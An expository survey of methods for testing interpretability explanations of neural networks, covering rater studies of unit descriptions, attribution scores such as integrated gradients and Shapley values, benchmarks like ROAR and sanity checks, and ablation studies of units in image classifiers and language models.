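More recent studies often test a verbal description of a unit. Raters usually see the images that activate the unit most and judge whether the description fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that contain the described concept. If a unit detects dogs, the description "animal" gets a perfect score, even though cats and horses don't activate the unit.

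Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the described concept across all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Labelling every image would have cost about $600 per description. They cut this to $0.72 by choosing the most informative images and combining raters' answers with a model's guesses. They then tested five ways of generating descriptions on 200 units in two networks.

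The average correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, and even a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in activation. The correlations were low partly because the workers made errors on about 13% of images. Two methods based on large language models scored 0.12, no better than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues think these methods focus too much on the strongest activations, which would be the same problem people had in the 99th-percentile test.

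Colin and colleagues removed the two-way choice. They showed participants a feature visualization, nine dataset examples and heatmaps of where the feature was active, then asked them to click where the feature would appear in a new photograph. Other participants described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for a model trained on labelled classes and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models. DINOv2, one of the general-purpose models, had the lowest score, but people were most confident when they described its features, so confidence is poor evidence that someone has understood a feature.

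Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance on tasks, but six models are too few to establish that. With so few, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. They found a correlation of −0.48 between click scores and ImageNet accuracy, which is close to the value for 835 models.

For language models, the raters are usually other language models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which one model writes a description of each latent, a prediction test scores the description, and the average of these scores is the score for the whole autoencoder. In a version called fuzzing, the rater reads a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

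*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) showed that a rule could pass this test without using the description. In stored tests of 500 latents from GPT-2 small, an early language model, the software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in texts where the latent was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that compared the number of marks with the number expected in inactive texts reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. Chen found no sign that those models were counting marks, and doesn't claim that published rankings are wrong. But a high score alone is weak evidence about the quality of a description. The descriptions did contain some information. On texts without these cues, one rater's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331, which fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions.

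Vision researchers have begun to use similar scores. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted one to sparse autoencoders for images. They found that the established interpretability measures did not correlate with the adapted score or with one another.

### Perfect predictions of the wrong quantity

All these tests concern a unit's activation, a(x), or how well a description matches it. They do not involve g, the later part of the network, so even perfect accuracy would not show that the unit matters to the network's task.

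As a control in the 2021 occlusion study, Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the squares had made the photographs too strange for the network by comparing its five highest-scoring classes before and after the squares were added. The two sets of classes overlapped for 97.8% of the images. Overlap is a loose criterion, and the class scores may have changed. Still, the squares that participants judged had been placed for their effect on one unit, and that effect did not have to change the classification.

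Oikarinen and colleagues list this among their limitations and say that testing explanations of a unit's effect on the output will need different methods. Barez and colleagues define a measure that comes closer to such a test. Their measure, debugging utility, is how much an explanation raises the chance that someone fixes a model's error, which a person could hardly do while knowing nothing about the output.

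Colin and colleagues wanted to show people features that the models rely on, so they first had to measure which features mattered. They trained a linear classifier on top of each model and scored every feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the classifier's output. For each of 559 photographs, they kept the three features with the highest scores. They ranked the features before any participant saw a picture, so the participants' clicks and descriptions did not affect the ranking.

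## Attribution scores and the tests that check them

Unlike a picture of a feature, a saliency map depends on the whole network, including the layers after the unit. But it scores individual pixels in one photograph rather than a feature's relevance across a task. The same pixel may fall on an ear in one photograph and on grass in the next, so averaging its scores over all photographs of Labradors reveals very little about ears. Even within one photograph, high scores over an ear don't show whether the network responded to the ear's shape, its colour or the texture of its fur.

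Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, warn against confusing what is typical of a class with what a classifier uses in one image. Wheels and handlebars may be typical of bicycles, but if something hides them in a photograph, the classifier has to rely on other evidence, such as the cyclist. Olah and Satyanarayan object to scoring individual pixels, because a pixel means little without its neighbours and changes with brightness. They applied attribution to the hidden layers instead, where a score can be assigned to a floppy-ear detector.

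### From pixels to hidden units

Their score for a neuron is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

a · ∂F/∂a

Here F is the class score. A channel's score is the sum of the scores at all its positions. If a neuron's activation is 5 and each extra unit of activation raises F by 3, the neuron's score is 15. If F changed at that same rate all the way down to zero activation, setting the activation to zero would lower F by exactly 15. Colin and colleagues used this score to choose which features to show people, and a version of it for language models is called attribution patching.

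But the rate is often not constant. Suppose a network turns its input x into a hidden activation y = 2x, and its output is F = min(y, 1). At x = 1, y is 2 and F is 1. A small change in y has no effect on F, so the gradient and the unit's score are both 0, even though setting y to 0 would lower F from 1 to 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this problem for input features. Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image:

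IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, the computer blends the baseline into the image in 20 to 300 steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient of F with respect to x is 2 for the first half of the blend and 0 for the second half. The average is 1 and x changes by 1, so x gets a score of 1.

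A year later, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden units. Their measure, conductance, is the part of the integrated gradients that passes through the unit y:

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Conductance multiplies the change in y at each step of the blend by the rate at which F responds to y there, then adds the products. In the example, y rises from 0 to 2. F rises one for one with y over the first half and stays flat over the second, so the conductance is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. Activation times gradient can also be too high. If F = max(0, y − 1) and y has risen from 0 to 1.1, F and the conductance are both 0.1, but activation times gradient gives 1.1.

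Dhamdhere and colleagues compared these scores with ablation in GoogLeNet. For each of 100 images, they took the ten channels with the highest conductance, ablated them one at a time and recorded the drop in the class score. Activation alone had a correlation of 0.07 with the drop, so how strongly a feature was present barely predicted how much the output depended on it. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79, and activation times gradient had 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the higher correlation of activation times gradient an artefact, because ablating a single channel is much like taking one large gradient step. Even so, it was the best of the three at predicting the effect of removing a single channel, and it takes less computation than conductance.

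They also used conductance to find channels that matter to a whole class. They combined each channel's scores over about 30 training images per class, kept the few highest-scoring channels and trained a simple classifier on those alone. With five channels, accuracy averaged over four sets of five classes was 68.85% for conductance, 56.94% for activation times gradient and 46.52% for activation. With 20 channels, the gap between conductance and activation times gradient shrank to about three points. These results show that the chosen channels carry information about the class. They are weaker evidence of relevance than the ablations because the new classifier replaces the network's own later layers.

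### Removing the highest-scoring pixels

Most tests of attribution scores were designed for pixels. Samek and colleagues divided each image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the regions by their scores. They then overwrote the regions with random values, starting with the highest-scoring one, and watched the class score f. Their measure is the average drop:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

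where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, k runs from 0 to L, and the angle brackets are an average over images. With 100 replacements, covering 15.7% of the image, they tested three kinds of heatmap on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the layers and divides it among the units that contributed, caused the largest drop on all three. On one collection, maps made from plain gradients did worse than a random order. All five authors of the study were also among the inventors of layer-wise relevance propagation, although the test itself doesn't assume anything specific to that method.

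Sundararajan and colleagues raised the main objection to this design. An image with patches of random pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange and not because the random pixels replaced evidence the network was using.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the first network failed because it had never been trained on such images.

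Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trained five networks from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy. If a method ranks pixels well, removing the top ones should take away what the task needs and leave the retrained networks with low accuracy. For comparison, they also removed pixels chosen at random and pixels chosen by an edge-detecting filter that doesn't use the network.

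| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet accuracy after removing the top 90% and retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41% |

Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Guided backpropagation, the plain gradient and integrated gradients all did worse than chance. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. Both did far better than chance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why, but they noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects.

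Retraining answers the objection about unnatural images, but it tests new networks rather than the one that produced the scores, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the original network recognizes Labradors by their ears and a heatmap correctly highlights the ears. A new network trained on images with the ears removed may learn to use the tails and do just as well, so the correct heatmap gets a bad result. ROAR therefore measures whether a ranking finds information that the rest of the image can't replace, which depends on the data as much as on the original network. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, since the shape of the hole can reveal that an ear was there. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which appeared in a new version at a 2026 workshop, reports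 that both ROAR and a related test called ROAD have a persistent bias connected with how blurry the maps are.

A more recent approach prepares the network for the test in advance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if the scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated error, and if the model's training covered the altered inputs that those interventions produce. A language model trained on text with masked words can meet the training condition when the intervention masks words. This approach removes the need for a second network, but it does not help with a model that someone else has already trained.

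### Randomizing the network

Another way to avoid unnatural images is to change the network instead of the images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working from the last layer back to the first, and compared each heatmap with the original at each stage. If a heatmap stays the same while the network loses everything it learned, the heatmap can't explain what the network learned. In a second test, they trained networks to memorize over 95% of a set of randomly shuffled labels, then compared their heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

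Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed because their maps, which resembled the output of an edge detector, barely changed when the weights changed.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But ignoring the signs of the scores, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the formula, which multiplies the gradient by the input, so the shapes in the photograph appear in the map whatever the network does. Someone looking at the map could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

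A method's failure on this test may be due partly to the images and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the test with images containing several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version because it highlighted the right object and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. A method can also pass without explaining anything. For example, a "heatmap" of numbers computed by scrambling the weights would change completely when the weights changed.

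### Two reasonable rules and their cost

Integrated gradients meets two conditions that sound like minimum requirements. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method that meets both cannot reliably answer some of the questions people most often use it to answer.

A method is complete if its scores φ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

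φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where X is drawn from the baseline, which may be a single black image or a whole dataset. A method is linear if it treats separate parts of a model separately. When the model is a sum f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), with no interaction between features, each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the entire model. SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values from game theory, is also complete and linear.

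A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and three possible models:

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = min(2x, 1)

f₃(x) = min(4x, 3 − 2x)

All three functions give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in each. A hidden unit that is alone in its layer likewise has a conductance of 1 in all three cases. But raising x slightly above 1 raises the output of f₁, doesn't affect f₂ and lowers the output of f₃. f₂ has the same saturated shape as the earlier example, where 1 seemed to be the right score because the output depended on the unit when compared with the baseline. That score is wrong as a measure of what a small change would do.

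Bilodeau and colleagues proved this in general. Choose any input, any feature, any behaviour of the model near that input and any score. If the class of models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks are, some model in it has both that behaviour and that score. Consider a rule that looks at the score and decides whether the model has a certain behaviour. Its sensitivity is how often it detects the behaviour when it is there, and its specificity is how often it correctly reports that it isn't, both taken for the worst-case model. For every such rule,

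specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and tossing a coin already achieves equality.

Attribution methods might do better on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the methods could answer two questions about individual features: whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. The first question matters to someone whose loan application has been refused. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler local methods, such as the gradient, did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, where each feature was one pixel, every method was near chance.

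All the usual attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. For a sufficiently small change to the input, the gradient correctly predicts the change in output. For larger changes, one can run the model many times on altered inputs and compare the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would determine whether a model uses ten watermark pixels, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, provided the output can't change faster than a known rate. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features.

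The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. When the input is compared with the baseline itself, completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the right total, but that total can be divided among interacting features in more than one way. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, while Shapley values assign ½ to each feature. They concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

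### Baselines and disagreements since 2025

Adding more axioms has not settled which attributions are right. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the existing axioms tend to lead to similar attributions, so agreement between two methods that obey the same axioms is weak evidence that either is right. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are collinear, meaning that they closely track one another, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once ("complete" here describes the ranking, not a sum). The proof relies on there being different models that do the task about equally well.

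The choice of baseline matters more than many of the refinements researchers have added to integrated gradients. A black baseline gives black pixels no credit, even if a black nose identifies the dog, because those pixels don't change during the blend. Several recent methods replace the straight blend with a curved path made by an image generator. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that these methods change the baseline and the path at once, and they tested the two separately on three datasets and two kinds of classifier. The scores were as good or better when they straightened the paths, and also when they replaced the generator's baselines with simple random noise. Averaging over many noise baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. Some of these measures involve deleting or inserting pixels, so the old concern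 about unnatural images applies to part of this result.

The measures themselves can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined three common criteria and proved that any two of them can rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of the criteria are easy to compare. Sufficiency tests whether the selected words alone preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness tests whether deleting them destroys it. Suppose a text of three words, A, B and C, gets a score of 1, and one explanation selects A while another selects C:

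| Selected word | Score with that word alone | Score without that word |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it preserves more of the score by itself, but C is better by comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the score by 0.4 instead of 0.1. Neither criterion is wrong, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice must depend on how the explanation will be used. Their worked example is the notices that American lenders must send to people they turn down. Some tests also favour certain methods by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that complete methods trivially pass a test of whether the scores add up to the change in output.

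The obvious way to test an internal feature's attribution score is to change the feature and see what happens. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for 116 features from sparse autoencoders, comparing their scores with the effects of steering. For both SHAP and integrated gradients, the size of the scores had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, which is better than chance but too weak to rank individual features with any confidence. The scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effect, but in the linear version of the experiment the weights of a simple probe did, with a correlation of 0.41. Steering pushes a feature beyond its usual activation, though, so a score that predicts the effects of steering poorly could still be a fair guide to how the model normally uses the feature.

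## Removing units from image classifiers

Ablation, or removing a unit, is the most direct test of whether a network depends on that unit. In 2018 two groups ablated units in image classifiers and seemed to reach opposite conclusions about units with clear meanings, which are the ones that make the best pictures.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, scored how strongly each unit favours one class:

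selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on Labradors and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit with the same average activation on every class scores 0, and one that is active for only one class scores 1.

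A useful unit can score low on the index. A unit that is equally active on half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and silent on the other half separates the two halves perfectly, but it scores only about 0.33. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they got similar results with mutual information, which also counts information about many classes.

They tested a small network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), a convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They fixed one unit's activation at zero, or a whole channel's in the convolutional networks, and recorded how much the error on test images rose. They did not retrain the networks after removing units or channels.

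Removing more selective units did not generally do more damage. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective units could be removed with almost no effect. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

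Morcos and colleagues concluded that it may be misleading to study highly selective units, or to search for the images that most activate a unit, as feature visualization does. But they had measured selectivity for classes, and they said their results might not apply to selectivity for features such as fur or wheels.

### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They repeated the ablations on two networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, and measured the effect on each class separately. One of their AlexNets sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom".

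Each class had 200 test images, so the overall change is the average of the 365 class changes:

overall drop = (drop₁ + drop₂ + … + drop₃₆₅) / 365

A drop of 23 points in one class adds 23/365, or about 0.06 points, to the overall drop. The two bedroom-like classes together add 38/365, or about 0.10 points, which is half of the total. Out of 73,000 photographs, the network classified 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms correctly. Some classes also improve slightly when a unit is removed, which shrinks the average drop further.

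The bed unit was not unusual. For more than half of the units in this network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points. No single removal in the three plotted layers lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%.

Even a meaningless change will probably lower accuracy on the worst-hit of 365 classes, so these figures need a comparison. Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer's activations onto random new axes, set one axis to zero and rotated back. Removing a random direction this way lowered the worst-hit class's accuracy less than removing a real unit did.

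The two groups agree about the data. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing a more selective unit tends to reduce overall accuracy less. But it does more damage to the class it affects most, so whether selective units matter more depends on which effect is measured. Descriptions of units also had some value for predicting the effects of removal. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's removal, based on how well the unit matched various human concepts. On networks the classifier had not seen, it was right for 38.67% of units. But it had been trained on the results of ablations in other networks, so it still required relevance measurements.

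Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from VGG-16, another classifier of places. They labeled each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by comparing the regions where the unit was most active with the objects a second model found there. Then they ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given class in the training images, and tested the removal of groups of units on new images. The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

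| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other places (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The last row shows that 20 units are nearly enough to recognize a ski resort, as well as being needed for it. This pattern held on average across all 365 classes.

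Bau and colleagues also found that units ranking among the four most important for many classes matched human concepts better than units important to one class or none. This is some of the best evidence that recognizable units matter more than average, but it is a correlation in one network and doesn't show which class a given unit matters to.

Averages can also hide the effects of removing units in newer models. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) removed attention heads, components of a transformer that move information between parts of an image. These heads had been pushing pictures of female doctors toward the label "nurse". Accuracy rose by 7.6 points on "doctor" and fell by 5.4 on "nurse", but the average over 19 classes rose only from 58.1% to 58.7%.

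Ablating every unit for every class takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for quicker ways to pick candidates. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to the hidden channels of ResNet-50 and grouped channels whose contributions to the output rose and fell together. Removing 2% of a layer's channels, chosen this way, greatly reduced accuracy on "black widow" and left other classes largely unaffected. Across ImageNet's classes, they could stop the network from recognizing a class by removing fewer channels if they chose them by contribution rather than by activation. One reason is that a very active channel may be lowering the score, which its activation alone doesn't reveal. Choosing by contribution also worked better in a vision transformer, though the ablations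 there were less effective overall.

Estimating a unit's importance from the size of its weights takes even less computation. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of the weights' absolute values predicted both the overall damage from removing the unit and the damage to the worst-hit class. This does not extend to individual weights. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that at most about 25% of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% that most affected accuracy, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

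### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit in place. Ablation therefore can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit, whatever outcome is measured.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added the average selectivity index of the network's units to the quantity that training minimizes:

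loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity)

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. For a ResNet-18 trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy did not return to its starting level until selectivity had fallen to 0.12. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5. In a network for CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 points.

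Training might move selectivity from single units into combinations of units, which the penalty does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had also become less selective, although hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers.

So a network can classify well with few class-selective units. The selective units in an ordinary network may still contribute to classification, because the retrained networks may have learned a different way to do the task. Retraining causes the same problem for ROAR.

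Networks may learn selective units that they can later do without because those units help early in training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-50 from the start of training. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell in the early and middle layers over the next few passes. Penalizing selectivity in those layers from the beginning made the finished network clearly worse, but starting the penalty after the first pass made almost no difference. Ranadive and colleagues suspect that selective units provide a crude shortcut at first and are mostly left over later, but they don't know how the shortcut helps.

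Layer depth may explain part of the dispute. In the fully trained ResNet-50, removing the most selective channels first did less damage than removing channels in random order, except in the last group of layers, where it did more. The bed unit and the ski resort units also came from the last convolutional layers of their networks.

Selectivity for something other than a class can mislead in the same way. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) examines a network that reconstructs images and identifies 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy noise. Restoring only those neurons did not improve the reconstruction.

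### When one unit can stand in for another

Suppose two units, a and b, both detect floppy ears, and the network's score is

y = min(1, a + b)

with a = b = 1. The score is 1. A small change in either activation leaves a + b well above 1, so both gradients are zero. Removing a gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, which is no drop, and removing b gives no drop either. But removing both takes the score from 1 to 0. Gradients and single ablations would both label the two units irrelevant, even though the whole score depends on them.

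Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a group's winnings among its members, avoid this. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that unit is added, taken over every possible order of adding the units one at a time. If a comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and b then changes nothing. If b comes first, b raises the score and a changes nothing. Each unit gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and the two values sum to the whole score.

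The values also leave something out. Compare a network with the score y = a · b, which needs both units:

| Score | Drop without a | Drop without b | Drop without both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 each |
| a · b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 each |

The Shapley values are the same in both rows, although removing one unit does no harm to the first network and makes the second fail. A value of 0.5 is a unit's share of the credit and does not predict the result of any particular removal.

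Redundancy of this kind is common in trained networks, and some training methods encourage it. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the network can't depend too much on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any single unit in that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most. The layer still contained the information about classes, but it was spread over more channels.

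The clearest measured example of redundancy comes from a language model. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a test of all 64 subsets of a group of six neurons. Removing any one of the six left the model's predictions almost unchanged. Redundancy varies, though, and in another group removing one neuron raised the measure of disruption from 0.05 to 7.37.

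*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) found large effects of the same kind with bigger components. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba, a different way of passing information between parts of an image. In the smallest version, removing one attention component lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.49 points on average. Removing all six lowered it by 20.6 points, nearly seven times the sum of the separate drops. Removing all six Mamba components lowered it by 3.9 points, 3.67 times the sum of their separate drops. Adding up the separate drops would therefore badly underestimate the effect of removing either group.

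Testing every group of units is impractical in a large network, since n units have 2ⁿ subsets. One compromise is to remove the units that look most important and then measure the rest again, in case some of them were backups for the removed units. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method of this type for transformers that compares a component's effect in the intact network with its effect after other components are removed.

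### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied Shapley values to all 17,216 channels (they call them filters) of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. A channel's value is

φᵢ = average over orders of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

where S is the set of channels that come before channel i in a given order, and V is the network's performance when only the listed channels work normally. V can be overall accuracy, accuracy on one class or anything else that a test can score.

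No computer could go through all the orders, so they used random samples and two shortcuts. They stopped following an order once so many channels were missing that the network effectively no longer worked. They also took further samples only for channels whose place in the top 100 was still in doubt. Each shortcut reduced the computation roughly tenfold. In a smaller network, simple sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per channel, while the faster method took fewer than 10,000 for most channels. The resulting estimates are better for finding the top channels than for giving exact values for the others.

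Removing the 10 channels with the highest values reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 randomly chosen channels did not change accuracy. When channels were ranked by conductance, the gradient-based score for hidden units, it took about twice as many removals to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

These results are consistent with the tiny overall effects of single ablations, because the ten channels are the most damaging of more than 17,000 and were removed together. They tended to be in the early layers, where some of the top channels responded to patterns such as white against black or vertical stripes. All the later layers receive their signals through channels like these. A high value may therefore mean that much of the network stops working without the channel, rather than that its feature helps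 to tell one class from another.

To find channels that serve a single class, Ghorbani and Zou excluded the 20% of channels that contributed most to overall accuracy and used accuracy on the class as V. For "carousel", removing the top ten channels cut accuracy on the class to 20%, while removing the top ten by conductance left it at 64%. Accuracy on other classes stayed about the same.

Changing V changes which channels matter. When V measured an attacker's success at fooling the network with altered images, the channels' values had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their values for ordinary accuracy. Removing the top 16 channels cut that attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy on normal images by 7 points. An attacker who knew about the removal could still design a new attack. In a network that classified faces by gender, removing the channels with the most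 negative values raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

A single performance score can also hide what a unit does. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the method so that V is the network's full output. For an image generator, each unit's contribution is then a set of images.

### Choosing a replacement value

These studies replaced a removed unit's activation with different values. Morcos and colleagues used zero, as did Bau and colleagues. Ghorbani and Zou used each channel's average activation, because zero would change the average strength of the signal reaching later layers.

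Morcos and colleagues had already found evidence against that plausible argument on CIFAR-10, where setting units to their average did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that their units output zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers receive zeros all the time but may rarely receive a channel that is at its average everywhere in the image. Zero has no such special status for most components of a transformer, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary there.

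Another option is resampling, which uses the component's activation on a different, randomly chosen input. This value is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong image. Resampling also changes the activation more, because two random activations typically differ by √2 times as much as one activation differs from the average. Consistent with this, Kousar and Zia found that resampling did more damage in MambaVision than substituting the average. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that harms the model's performance least, so that the score doesn't include damage from a badly chosen value.

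The choice of replacement values matters most when an experimenter keeps a few components and replaces all the others. In a test on language models, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that a prediction survived in 33% of cases when the other components were replaced with zeros, and in 3% when they were replaced by resampling. When the same few components were removed instead, the two methods differed by only seven points. The ski resort result that kept only 20 units used zeros, so it may be less reliable than the result that removed those 20 units.

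Removing units, like removing pixels, may lower accuracy just by disturbing the network, whatever value replaces their activations. The usual check is to remove random units. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing a set of connected units from vision transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81. But if the random units were barely active, removing them hardly disturbed the network, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a signal's content from the effect of its size.

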